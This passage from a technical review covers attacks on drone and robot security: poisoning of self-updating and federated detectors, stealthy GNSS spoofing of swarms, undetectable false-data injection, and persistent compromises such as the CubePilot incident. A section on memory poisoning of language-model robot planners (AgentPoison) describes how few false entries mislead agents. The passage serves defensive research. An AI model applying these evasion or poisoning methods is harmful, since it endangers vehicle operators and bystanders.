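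*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyzes the general case of a detector that accepts any data point within a fixed radius of the average of past data. If the average always covers n points, an attacker can move it by at most i/n radii with i points. The rule above is the case where n is 100, so 500 points can move the average by five radii. If the detector starts with n points and discards none, the attacker can move the average by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so the same shift takes at least 14,700 points. But this detector also adapts more and more slowly to genuine changes, and following those changes was the reason for updating it.

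Limiting the attacker's share of the data works better. If the attacker supplies a share v and the rest is genuine, the expected shift never exceeds

v / (1 − v)

radii, however long the attack lasts. The further the average moves, the harder the genuine data pull it back, until the two effects balance. A share of 5 percent moves the average by about a twentieth of the radius, and a share of half moves it by one radius. The formula assumes that the detector goes on accepting genuine data. If the average moves so far that the detector starts to reject them, the pull weakens. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyse a detector that reloads a safe version and stops updating when false alarms exceed a set rate.

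A drone doesn't always have this protection. While someone is spoofing its receiver, every GNSS reading is false, so v is 1 and the formula sets no limit. If the detector instead learns from data pooled from 20 equally long flights, only one of which was spoofed, v is 0.05.

### Experiments on industrial and office systems

Most poisoning experiments use data from systems other than vehicles. Kravchik and colleagues used recordings from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for research. Their attacker controlled one water-level sensor and knew everything about the detector, a neural network retrained on data that raised no alarm. The researchers generated false readings that moved step by step towards the planned attack. The simpler of their two methods hid all seven attacks when the detector processed two readings at a time. With 30 readings at a time, the method failed for one attack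 and needed far more poisoned data for most of the others.

Earlier that year, two of the same researchers had reached the opposite conclusion in *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020). They used the same two kinds of method on SWaT data, and the detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. Whether poisoning succeeds therefore seems to depend heavily on how engineers set up the detector. In the later study, halving the threshold defeated many attempts, and the threshold could go lower still without causing false alarms in that dataset. Running a short-sequence and a long-sequence detector together also helped. In one test on artificial signals, the attacker needed eight poisoned samples against one detector, five against the other and 62 against both.

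A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to notice than a shifted threshold because the detector works normally until a chosen pattern appears. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted triggers in detectors trained on the dataset that Farrukh and Khan used. It was enough to alter 0.001 percent of the training data, which would be about 160 records in the full set. Triggers based on packet timing worked best, and the detectors' performance on other traffic did not drop.

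In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) attacked the memory of a self-updating detector that, much like Farrukh and Khan's, replays stored examples at each update. The data again came from an ordinary network. Giving 1 percent of the stored examples false labels cut accuracy from 0.9995 to 0.0053. A version that replayed no old examples scored almost exactly the same, so the false labels seem to have cancelled the whole benefit of the store. A hidden trigger did less visible damage, because overall accuracy stayed above 0.97 even though 95 to 100 percent of attacks that carried the trigger got through. Farrukh and Khan's final test would reject an update that caused the collapse in accuracy, but it would probably accept one that let triggered attacks through, unless the stored test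 data contained the trigger.

### Learning shared across a swarm

Drones in a swarm can use federated learning to train a detector together without sharing their raw data. Each drone trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends the trained copy to a coordinator, which averages the copies. *An Efficient Privacy-preserving Intrusion Detection Scheme for UAV Swarm Networks* combines federated learning with continuous updating and reports 99.99 percent accuracy on one drone dataset. Because the coordinator never receives the recordings, it can't check whether a drone trained on false ones.

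*Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues, 2026) tests how two compromised drones could affect a spoofing detector shared by ten, in a simulation using data from a single GPS receiver. The compromised drones trained their copies of the detector to accept spoofed signals whose strength was typical of genuine ones, tripled the size of their updates and reported 99 percent accuracy. The table gives the share of these spoofed signals that the shared detector then accepted as genuine.

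| How the coordinator combined the models | Triggered signals accepted |
|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 63.7% |
| Plain average | 87.8% |
| Average weighted by reported accuracy | 94.0% |
| FLTrust (favours updates similar to one from trusted data) | 71.5% |
| Median of each model parameter | 70.1% |
| Multi-Krum (keeps the updates closest to one another) | 64.3% |
| Behavioural probing with median | 61.0% |

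In behavioural probing, the researchers' own method, the coordinator takes spoofed signals from a trusted set and changes one feature at a time to a normal-looking value. It then lowers its trust in any drone whose model accepts far more of these altered signals than the other drones' models do. When compromised models matched uncompromised models' responses to these probes, their trigger stopped working.

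Multi-Krum did nearly as well and needed much less computing, but the coordinator has to estimate the number of attackers in advance. When the estimate was two but four drones were compromised, acceptance rose to 28 points above the attack-free level. Probing doesn't require that estimate, but it needs most of the drones to be honest and to have similar data. When the drones had seen very different proportions of spoofed signals, probing flagged none of the attackers and protected the detector about as well as the median alone. Real swarms probably resemble this harder case, since one drone may work near a spoofer while the rest fly elsewhere. Even without an attack, the detector caught only 53 percent of spoofed signals, so the experiment is better evidence about ways of averaging than about spoofing detection.

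### Robots that store memories

Some robots plan their actions with a language model that consults a written memory of past tasks when a similar situation arises. An attacker can poison this memory without retraining the model. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) warns that one false entry could mislead a robot about where an object is, what a tool can do or which safety rule applies.

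*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks of this kind. One of them, *AgentPoison* (2024), targeted systems including a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), it succeeded more than 80 percent of the time with less than 0.1 percent of the memory poisoned, which for the driving agent would be fewer than 23 entries. Li and colleagues also describe an attack that supplies accurate experiences that don't hold as general rules. For example, an inspection drone might learn at a treeless site that flying low saves power, then fly low over a forest.

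*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that attacks on software agents without a body succeeded 50 percent of the time on average, and more often when the agent wrote to and read from its memory more readily. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that one poisoned observation could influence later sessions, though the effect varied widely between memory systems.

*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) describes a robot experiment that involved no attacker but shows why such an attack could be hard to spot. Researchers swapped the contents of a robot control program's memory. Early on, the program's next planned movements did not reveal which target it would choose, but all 24 runs in each condition later went to the target in memory. A monitor that checks only the next movement could therefore miss the corruption until late in the task.

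None of these experiments poisoned a detector or memory on an operating vehicle. They show that the methods work on recorded data and in software, but provide little evidence of how often an outsider could get enough false data into a real drone.

### Safeguards on updating

A small set of trusted records gives defenders data that the attacker has not influenced. Jedrzejczak and colleagues cut their trusted set from 6,000 records to 600 and still flagged every compromised drone when the drones' data were similar. When they gave 30 percent of the trusted records false labels, the detection rate fell to 83 percent, so the set needs protection. It also needs occasional updates because it goes out of date, as a detector does.

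Testing a model on trusted data won't reveal a trigger that is missing from that data. Spelter and colleagues therefore train a second model on trusted data, alter one feature at a time, and rank the features by how differently the two models respond. In their tests, the poisoned feature ranked first or second. Engineers can then remove suspicious training records or the parts of the network that respond to the trigger.

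Capping the update rate slows an attacker down. If the baseline can rise by only 0.1 metres per flight, a one-metre shift takes ten flights instead of 40 seconds. The attacker can still achieve that shift eventually, so the detector also needs a limit on its total distance from the last version that someone reviewed. If a legitimate change, such as a heavier camera, exceeds that limit, the separate payload models that Choi and colleagues suggest are safer than letting the detector learn the change.

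Delayed acceptance keeps new data out of training until other evidence supports it. For example, if a drone lands on a surveyed pad and its GNSS position is 18 metres off, the maintenance computer can discard the whole flight's data. This check would miss an attacker who stops spoofing before the landing. *Securing Intelligent Autonomous Systems Through Artificial Intelligence*, by Mani, Bhargava and colleagues, proposes a filter that separates verified from unverified data and records where each item came from, but reports no tests of it. Alarms that signal changes in the data are a poor substitute for delayed acceptance. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of networks of connected devices, none of these alarms coincided with examples that an attacker had mislabelled.

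Rollback returns the detector to a version from before the poisoning. Engineers also have to delete the false data, or the next update will bring the problem back. In a robot's memory, that includes any general rule the robot derived from a false entry, which is hard to find without a record of where each rule and entry came from. Li and colleagues report that the security organisation OWASP recommends such records, along with separate memory stores and automatic expiry of suspicious entries. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attacks that corrupt a few updates from those that corrupt a steady share of them. Rollback suits the first kind, but against the second, defenders have to limit the source of the false data.

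Human review is easiest between missions. A small drone has to land to recharge, so its detector can stay fixed in flight and update on the ground, where the operator can test and sign the new version. This also preserves attestation, because a detector that changes in flight no longer matches any approved hash. Reviewers can't read thousands of records after each flight, but they can check how far the baseline moved, which flights moved it and whether the new version still catches a set of known attacks.

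An underwater vehicle on a mission of several months has no such pause. Its designers can let the detector adapt within a fixed distance of the last reviewed version, but it will raise more false alarms if the sea changes beyond what this limit allows for.

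## Small undetected errors that add up during a mission

An attacker can send a vehicle badly off course without poisoning its detector. If the attacker keeps every false reading within the detector's tolerance, each one adds only a small error and doesn't set off the alarm. Unless something removes those errors, the total can keep growing until the mission ends.

While a position estimate is still accurate, a small disturbance can produce only a small residual. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) gives a bound on the residual for drones that combine GNSS and inertial data, based on the estimation error and the size of the GNSS disturbance. Because the estimate follows the false readings, each one can go a little further than the last and still leave a small residual.

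Small undetected errors may not add up to anything serious. The controller may correct them, the mission may end before they matter, or another reference may contradict the false one.

### What feedback corrects

A controller corrects only the errors that appear in its estimate, so when a spoofer shifts the estimated position, the correction steers the drone off course. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated this with the ArduPilot autopilot. As they slowly increased a false GNSS offset, the drone moved 1.01 metres for each metre of offset, up to 5.62 metres. Its telemetry showed no displacement, and its built-in checks raised no alarm.

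How far the error can go depends on the vehicle's motion as well as on the detector. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths analysed an attacker who alters the sensor readings that reach a Kalman filter without ever setting off the alarm. Rearranging their equations for the filter gives

e(k+1) = F e(k) − L r(k) + v(k)

Here e is the error in the estimated state, r is the residual, L is the filter's gain and v is a random disturbance. F describes how the state changes from one step to the next without correction. Genuine readings pull e back towards zero, but false readings may not, because the attacker can choose any r within the detector's limit. Whether old errors fade then depends on F alone.

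Suppose F is a single number, f. As in the earlier cumulative sum example, the gain is 0.1, the residual is held at one metre, and there are five readings a second. With no random disturbance, the error grows as follows.

| f | Error after 10 seconds | After one minute | After two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.0 m | 9.5 m | 10.0 m |
| 1 | 5 m | 30 m | 60 m |
| 1.01 | 6.4 m | 188 m | about 3,900 m |

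If f is below one, old errors fade and the total levels off. Room temperature behaves this way because it tends to return to the temperature of the surroundings. A drone pushed off course horizontally does not drift back by itself, so f is one and the error grows steadily. Halving the detector's threshold would halve the growth rate of 30 metres a minute, but the error would still have no maximum. If f is above one, existing error produces more error, so the total grows faster and faster.

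Murguia and Ruths calculated the most harm an attacker could do without raising an alarm, and used the result to measure the advantage of the cumulative sum over the chi-squared test. They assumed a linear system, normally distributed noise and a filter in steady state, and their example was a simulated chemical reactor. Their attacker also has to know what the filter predicts. In *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020), the attacker can work this out because it reads the sensor measurements and knows the estimator perfectly. That attacker keeps alarms at their usual rate instead of preventing them all, which allows it to inject slightly more false data.

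A spoofer outside the vehicle will rarely know this much, so the calculation gives a worst case.

### When better control makes things worse

Some machines are unstable without constant control, like a broom balanced on a hand. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) proves that an attacker can make some of these machines deviate as far as desired from their intended state while leaving almost no evidence.

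The attacker first shifts the sensor data very slightly, then increases the shift exactly as the machine's own instability would increase a real error. The controller receives the true state minus this shift and keeps that false state near the target, so the true state moves away from the target as the shift grows. Only the small initial change produces unusual evidence, which fades as the controller settles the false state.

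A controller that settles faster removes evidence of an attack sooner, which makes the system more vulnerable. This is a strong argument against the idea that feedback protects the vehicle, although flight still requires good feedback. Khazraei and colleagues note that a less accurate vision system can make such an attack easier to detect but also worsens normal control.

Under their definition, an attack is stealthy if no possible detector's chance of catching it exceeds that detector's chance of a false alarm by more than a chosen small margin. They illustrated the result with a simulated pendulum that a neural network balanced from camera images. The attack started from a shift of 0.001 radians and tipped the pendulum to an unsafe angle. When the attacker had a good estimate of the true angle, the residual stayed at its normal level.

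The proof by Khazraei and colleagues assumes that the attacker knows how the machine moves and can falsify both its camera images and its other sensor readings. They expect that altering the images would usually require access to the camera's software or its connection to the controller. Their conditions are sufficient for such an attack but not necessary, so a machine that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable. For drones, Park and Yoo cite a 2024 proof by Khazraei, Meng and Pajic that a stealthy GPS attack can cause unlimited deviation in a single vehicle.

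### Attacks that leave no evidence in the readings

Stealthy attacks depend on noise or a loose threshold, but an undetectable attack would succeed even with perfect sensors. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define one by the condition

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

The left side is the system's readings when it starts in state x₁ and is under attack u. The right side is the readings it would give if it started in state x₂ with no attack.

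For example, suppose GNSS is the inspection drone's only source of position. If the receiver has reported a point five metres too far east since the drone was switched on, its readings match those of a drone that started five metres further east. A false drift of three centimetres a second, present from the start, is just as hard to find because the drone could have been moving at that speed all along.

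When a drift begins halfway through the flight, the reported velocity changes by three centimetres a second although the drone has not accelerated. Perfect sensors would reveal this mismatch, but the noise in real sensors hides it, so the attack is stealthy but not undetectable.

Pasqualetti and colleagues compare three kinds of monitor. A static monitor checks each set of readings separately, a dynamic monitor also checks how the readings change over time, and an active monitor adds a test signal. Static monitors miss any attack that changes only the system's state, because the readings still agree with one another. Dynamic monitors are much harder to evade, because the false data must fit the system's equations of motion at every moment.

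Adding a test signal, known as physical watermarking, does not further improve the worst case. In a linear system, the response to the test signal adds to the response to the attack, so the signal does not reveal an attack that was undetectable without it. Watermarking can still expose replayed readings, which are not the worst case.

The analysis assumes an attacker who has unlimited computing power and always knows the system's equations and exact state. Few attackers come close to this, but designers can still use the condition to find which combinations of sensors leave the system vulnerable. In the drone example, the equality would no longer hold if the drone also received an accurate position from a source the attacker cannot alter.

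Ueda and Kwon (2024), in *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation*, tested such an attack on a real TurtleBot 3, a two-wheeled robot that a separate computer steered over a network. The attack altered both the commands sent to the robot and the position reports it sent back. In one test, it halved the speed commands and doubled the reported displacement. The robot moved at 0.01 metres a second instead of 0.02, but the controller received reports of the planned path. In another test, the robot followed a mirror image of its planned path while its reports again appeared normal.

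The controller's tracking errors looked the same with and without the attack, so there was no residual for a detector to add up. The physical error still accumulated. A robot moving at half its apparent speed has driven only 10 metres when it seems to have driven 20.

The attacker had to know the robot's starting position and heading and the general form of its equations of motion, but not its wheel size, its mass or the controller's settings. The attacker also needed control of both directions of the link. An intruder on the radio link could not carry out this attack on a drone that runs its position control on board, but might be able to on a vehicle steered by a remote computer.

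As a countermeasure, Ueda and Kwon propose that the robot calculate a number from its true state and send it with its reports. The controller makes the same calculation from the reported state and compares the results. A formula like x² + y² would be easy to defeat, because doubling both coordinates always quadruples the result and an attacker could correct for that. A less symmetrical formula has no such simple correction. The method also depends on the robot knowing its own position. If a spoofer has already deceived the robot's GNSS receiver, both calculations will use the same false position and agree.

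### Short missions and second references

Short missions limit the harm. A false drift of three centimetres a second adds up to 54 metres in half an hour, by which time a small drone usually has to land. But 54 metres is enough to make it land in the wrong place, and the 160-metre deviation in the simulations by Dash and colleagues occurred on a flight of only five kilometres. Errors can grow larger on longer missions. An error of one millimetre a second on an underwater vehicle would grow to about 2.6 kilometres in 30 days.

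An independent reference protects better because it can stop the error from growing altogether, as the map of the walls could for the indoor robot that RIDS protected. This works only while the attacker cannot alter both the reference and the readings it checks. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026), for instance, considers a simulated drone whose GNSS and lidar readings are both under attack.

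In a swarm, each drone can check its GNSS position against its neighbours' GNSS positions and the distances between them, measured by radio. This check works well if a spoofer deceives one drone, but not if every drone's position shifts together.

### Why measured distances miss a common shift

Suppose two drones are 50 metres apart. If spoofing moves the first drone's reported position five metres further from the second, the distance between their reported positions becomes 55 metres. The radio still measures 50 metres, so the check detects a conflict. If spoofing moves both reported positions five metres east, the distance between them stays at 50 metres and the check detects nothing.

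The same is true for any number of drones. If z₁ and z₂ are two reported positions and the attack adds the same shift c to both, then

(z₁ + c) − (z₂ + c) = z₁ − z₂

The shift c cancels out of every comparison, so a more sensitive radio or a more elaborate vote among the drones would not help detect it. Park and Yoo point out that this follows from established results on locating networks of radios, which show that distances can determine a network's shape but not its position on the map.

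They tested this on a simulated swarm of eight drones. Two existing methods used only reported positions and the distances between drones. Two others also used anchors on half the drones. The table gives the probability that each method scores an attacked run higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Drift of 2 cm/s | 5 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of distances | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
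| Search for positions that fit the reports and distances | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Anchors | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Anchors and distances | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second row uses a simplified version of the search. The full version flagged one attacked run in 60, which is below its 5 percent false alarm rate.

A real attacker is unlikely to shift every drone by exactly the same amount. The best-known practical method is GNSS-WASP, which Tibaldo and colleagues demonstrated on commercial receivers in 2025. For two receivers about ten metres apart and one kilometre from the centre of the attack, it preserved the distance between them with an average error of 0.97 metres. Park and Yoo assumed that this error shrinks in proportion to distance from the centre. For drones five metres apart, this gave a distortion of only millimetres, and the distance check remained ineffective even when they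 made the distortion about 100 times larger.

### How slow an undetected drift has to be

Anchors reveal a common shift because they give some drones a position that does not depend on GNSS. But anchors can drift too. For example, a camera that matches landmarks to a map may slowly lose its alignment with the map. That drift sets a speed below which an attack can escape detection.

Let g be the fastest rate at which the anchor can drift, T the length of the mission and ts the time when the attack begins. Even without an attack, the anchor and GNSS can disagree by gT at the end of the mission, so the threshold has to be at least that high. In the worst case for the defender, the anchor drifts in the same direction as the attack and hides another gT. An attack with a constant speed v has T − ts seconds to move the swarm, so it sets off the alarm only if

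v(T − ts) − gT > gT

Park and Yoo derived the resulting detection floor, v*, and added a term for the noise in individual anchor readings:

v* = 2g / (1 − ts/T) + noise term

They checked this with simulated attacks that began a quarter of the way through each run (ts/T = 0.25). The formula predicts that the floor rises by 2.67 centimetres a second for each centimetre a second of anchor drift. The measured rise was 2.66, with a noise term of 1.3 centimetres a second. The close match is partly luck, since the test covered only five drift rates and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.09 to 3.23.

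When the anchor drifts one centimetre a second, the measured detection floor is about four centimetres a second. An attacker who stays just below that floor for the last 225 seconds of a 300-second mission can move the swarm about nine metres. The table applies the same calculation to other anchors.

| Anchor drift | Detection floor | Undetected displacement in 225 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 cm/s | 2.9 m |
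| 0.5 cm/s | 2.6 cm/s | 5.9 m |
| 1 cm/s | 4.0 cm/s | 8.9 m |
| 2 cm/s | 6.6 cm/s | 14.9 m |

The first row applies to a fixed radio beacon, which does not drift. Multiplying the formula by T − ts shows that anchor drift allows a displacement of 2gT, or six of the nine metres in the example, no matter when the attack begins. An attacker who waits can move the swarm faster but has less time to do it.

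The other three metres are less certain because the default simulation lasted only 80 seconds, and Park and Yoo did not derive how the noise term changes with mission length. If noise hides a fixed distance instead of a fixed speed, it would add only about 0.8 metres, and the total would be just under seven metres.

The floor also applies only to drifts of constant speed. An attack that started slowly and then accelerated delayed detection from 5.9 to 33.4 seconds. Defenders can also do better if the detector can learn the anchor's drift from a period known to be free of attacks. In another test, this reduced the undetected displacement from 4.80 metres to 0.36.

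A detector that looks for changes over time can do better than the floor, because the disagreement between GNSS and the anchor changes at a different rate once the attack begins. If the attack starts at the same moment as the anchor's drift and grows in the same way, there is no such change, and the readings fit a drifting anchor as well as they fit an attack.

### An alarm from data the autopilot already had

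A drift shared by the whole swarm can also be detected without anchors. Each drone's estimator compares GNSS with the drone's own inertial sensors, and the shared drift does not cancel out in that comparison. Park and Yoo recorded the residuals from simulated ArduPilot flights and analysed them afterwards with a separate monitor, which smoothed the residuals and looked for an unusual peak. It detected the attack in all 20 runs at each of four drift speeds, from 2 to 20 centimetres a second. ArduPilot's own check raised no alarm at any speed.

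The autopilot's data therefore contained the evidence, but the built-in check was too loose to respond to it. That looseness is reasonable for a check that mainly has to catch sudden faults. The separate monitor raised a false alarm in one of ten attack-free runs. At 90 seconds per run, that is about four false alarms an hour, although ten runs are too few for a reliable estimate.

The monitor also could not reliably detect slow attacks. It caught all ten attacks at one centimetre a second but only one in ten at half that speed, which its false alarm rate alone could explain. At the slower speed, the error grows to nine metres in half an hour.

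### Recovering the swarm's true position

An alarm would tell the swarm's operator that GNSS was wrong but not where the drones were. Park and Yoo use the anchored drones to locate the rest:

1. The drones measure the distances between them by radio.
2. A central computer works out the shape of the swarm from those distances. The shape alone does not fix the swarm's location or direction, and it could be a mirror image.
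3. The computer moves and turns the shape until it fits the anchored positions, and it rejects anchors that disagree with most of the others.
4. The fitted shape gives a position for every drone, including those without anchors.

One trusted anchor is enough to detect a common shift, but the swarm needs three that are not in a straight line to recover every position. It needs at least four anchors if one may be false, and at least seven if three may be false.

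In 20 simulated runs with eight drones, four of them anchored, spoofing moved the swarm about ten metres. The method located the anchored drones to within 0.33 metres and those without anchors to within 0.39 metres. In five further runs, the anchors came from simulated camera images of landmarks instead of artificial position data. The error for drones without anchors was 0.071 metres, after a drift of 3.2 metres.

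The drift in the camera test was deliberately smaller. The landmark system was accurate to about six centimetres while the drone stayed within roughly four metres of its intended position, but the error rose sharply once landmarks left the camera's view. A landmark system like this would have to correct the position well before the displacement reached nine metres. A wider camera view or more landmarks should help.

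The method also depends on most anchors being trustworthy. The error was 0.31 metres with a quarter of the anchors false, but 2.27 metres with half of them false. A 10 percent rate of shared failures, in which anchors fail in the same way, cut detection from 100 percent to 17 percent. Mixing types of anchor, such as cameras and radio beacons, makes shared failures less likely. Large swarms also need faster software, because the calculation took 139 milliseconds for 64 drones, too long for ten updates a second.

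### Detecting a transmitter that is too close

Anchors add cost and weight, so detecting a common shift with ordinary GNSS receivers would be useful. In a November study, *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, Park and Yoo (2026) look for traces that GNSS-WASP leaves in the signals.

If one antenna sends all the false satellite signals, they travel the same extra distance to a given drone. The receiver treats that shared delay as an error in its own clock, so every drone calculates nearly the same position and the formation appears to collapse. Checks of the distances between drones detect this easily. GNSS-WASP avoids the apparent collapse by placing a separate transmitter for each satellite a few kilometres from the swarm, so that the signals arrive from roughly the right directions.

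Those transmitters are still far closer than the satellites they imitate. A real satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, and its signal crosses a swarm as an almost flat wave. The wave from a nearby transmitter is curved, so it reaches the outer drones slightly late. For a drone at distance q from the swarm's centre and a transmitter at distance d, the extra path is about

q² / (2d)

With q = 45 metres and d = 5 kilometres, this is 20 centimetres, compared with well under a millimetre for a real satellite. The attacker can delay the whole signal but cannot remove the curve, because any delay affects every drone equally.

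Twenty centimetres is less than the 30-centimetre error the study sets for a single distance measurement. The test therefore combines ten seconds of measurements from 16 drones and up to eight satellites. It allows for unknown clock errors in the receivers, unknown delays in the attacker's signals and small errors in the swarm's measured shape. It then checks whether the remaining pattern fits a nearby source better than a distant one. Allowing for the clock errors removes most of the evidence, because each receiver's unknown error can explain whatever part of the pattern all the satellites share.

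Turning the formation provides more evidence because the drones then move at different velocities, so a nearby transmitter produces a different Doppler shift (a change in frequency due to motion) at each drone. The table shows how often the test detected transmitters five kilometres away. The ranges cover two times of day with different satellite positions.

| Flight | Error in Doppler speed | Ten-second windows with an alarm |
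|---|---|---|
| Straight | 5 cm/s | 13–60% |
| Turning at 5 degrees a second | 5 cm/s | 47–86% |
| Turning at 5 degrees a second | 0.5 cm/s | 100% |

Tibaldo and colleagues' countermeasure, which compares known distances between receivers, detected at most 5 percent of windows on the same data. The new test was designed to raise at most one false alarm in 512 windows, or about 0.7 an hour if the windows do not overlap.

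Even the lowest detection rate in straight flight could be useful on a long mission if each window's chance of an alarm were independent. A 13 percent chance per window would give about a 98 percent chance of at least one alarm in five minutes. But receiver errors often persist from one second to the next, and persistent errors can look like the effect of a nearby transmitter. When Park and Yoo simulated errors that lasted two seconds or more, detection in straight flight fell to between 0 and 12 percent. Swarms that turned and had precise Doppler measurements still detected spoofing in every window, so a swarm that suspects spoofing would do best to turn.

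Attacking slowly does little to evade this test. The curve depends on the transmitter's distance, not on how far the attack has moved the swarm, so the evidence is present from the start. In a simulated attack that grew by one metre a second, a turning swarm with precise Doppler raised the alarm after 1.5 seconds, when its reported position had moved only 1.5 metres. Park and Yoo tested only that speed, but the geometry gives no reason to expect a slower drift to be harder to detect.

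An attacker can avoid detection by moving the transmitters further away. For a swarm 90 metres wide in straight flight, the test detected the attack in fewer than half of all windows once the transmitters were between 3.4 and 5.6 kilometres away. The distance needed rises with the square of the swarm's width, and was 42 to 65 kilometres for a swarm 300 metres wide. Searching for better transmitter positions helped much less, reducing the evidence from a 16-drone swarm by at most 1.8 percent even when the attacker knew the test.

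Park and Yoo ran both studies entirely in simulation. The parallax study leaves out reflections from buildings and how a receiver behaves as false signals take over from real ones. They next plan to feed recorded and artificial signals into real receivers by cable. An identical shift across all the drones would still pass the parallax test, but would require signal sources as far away as the satellites. The test also cannot estimate how far the swarm has moved, so the drones would still need anchors to recover their true positions.

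## Compromises that persist and spread between missions and vehicles

An intruder's access can outlast a mission, unlike a position error, because it sits in software, keys and maintenance laptops that people reuse on the next mission. This access usually builds up in stages, as malicious code enters one device, survives a restart and then reaches other devices that trust the first. If nobody fixes the flaw that let the code in, the intruder can return after a clean-up.

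### From one device to the next

Researchers have shown on cars that an attack can spread through maintenance equipment. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) recounts experiments from 2011 in which a virus on a repair shop's diagnostic computer spread to a car when mechanics connected the two, and gave the attackers control of the car. A drone fleet that shares one maintenance laptop has a similar weakness. In another experiment, the researchers broke in by phone and rewrote the car's software to accept later connections without authentication, so they no longer needed the original flaw.

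Updates can reach many more machines at once. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that an attacker took over the update system of cPGuard, a product for web-hosting servers, and sent a malicious update to nearly 3,000 of them. The attacker did not have to break into each server because the servers already trusted the update system.

A phone app can also be an entry point. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) disclosed two flaws in Unitree's four-legged Go2 robot. In firmware version 1.1.7, anyone who could reach the robot's messaging system could run code with full privileges without logging in. In version 1.1.11, altering the action programs stored in the owner's phone app had the same result. In both demonstrations, Laflamme and a fellow researcher tied their code to a button press on the robot's handheld controller, which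 made the access persistent. Reinstalling the robot's firmware might not be enough to remove the second compromise, because the altered programs would still be on the phone.

An intruder who has compromised one vehicle can exploit the trust between vehicles and their control station. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station*, summarises a talk in which the security researcher Nick Aleks described infecting one drone and using it to compromise the station or other drones. The station and other drones already communicate with the infected drone and place some trust in it, so its messages attract less suspicion than those from an unknown device.

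The PX4 autopilot had the kind of flaw that keeps such routes open. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) that anyone with access to PX4's MAVLink interface could run system commands on the autopilot without cryptographic authentication. CISA rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 but knew of no attacks that had used it. PX4's developers recommend turning on message signing for every link except USB. Signing makes the autopilot reject commands from anyone without a secret key. USB, the usual connection for maintenance laptops, remains unprotected, and each owner or manufacturer has to turn signing on for the other links.

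### The CubePilot incident

CubePilot is an Australian company whose autopilots are used in drones, boats, submarines and rovers. On 24 July 2026, an attacker gained control of the DNS settings for its domain, cubepilot.org. DNS translates website names into server addresses, so the attacker could send CubePilot's visitors to other servers. The attacker also obtained valid security certificates for all the domain's subdomains. *Дронам едва не промыли мозги. Хакеры захватили инфраструктуру CubePilot* (Antipov, 2026) reports that browsers therefore showed an ordinary secure connection and gave no warning.

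CubePilot regained control the same day, revoked the certificates and informed the authorities. Hollingworth's *CubePilot boss confirms defence systems taken offline after 'security incident'* reports that the chief executive, Philip Rowse, announced a "security incident" on LinkedIn and told customers not to log in to any CubePilot service. The company took its customer forum, documentation site and services for manufacturers offline. It later warned in a security notice that the attacker might have captured passwords entered on 24 July.

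The notice also told customers not to install firmware downloaded on 24 or 25 July until CubePilot had checked it, according to SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026). CubePilot considered earlier downloads safe. It may have included the 25th because computers store DNS answers for a while, so some could have kept contacting the attacker's servers after the company regained the domain.

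By 31 July, CubePilot had not confirmed any altered firmware or interference with drones, but its check was still under way (Antipov describes this as the most worrying part of the incident). The known harm was limited to a hijacked website and possibly stolen passwords.

The incident still matters for firmware because a website certificate shows only that a server controls a domain, not that the manufacturer made the file on that server. A signature on the firmware itself can show this if the manufacturer keeps the signing key off its web servers. A drone that refuses files without this signature would then reject altered firmware from an attacker who controlled only the domain.

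### What a captured vehicle gives away

An attacker who obtains one drone can expose the rest of its fleet. In MAVLink's signing scheme, the drone and its ground station share one secret key, so anyone who copies the key the drone uses to check commands can also sign them. For a contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, kore (2026), in *AEROSPACE VILLAGE STARPWN CTF Defcon 34*, worked from a 16-kilobyte copy of an ArduPilot autopilot's permanent storage. The copy contained the complete signing key, which an attacker could use to pose as an authenticated ground station.

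Contest organisers supplied the copy, so the exercise does not show how hard it is to extract storage from a damaged aircraft. But drones in the field do not always protect their data. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the companion computer was unencrypted in a Russian Molniya drone that killed three civilians in Ukraine in July 2026.

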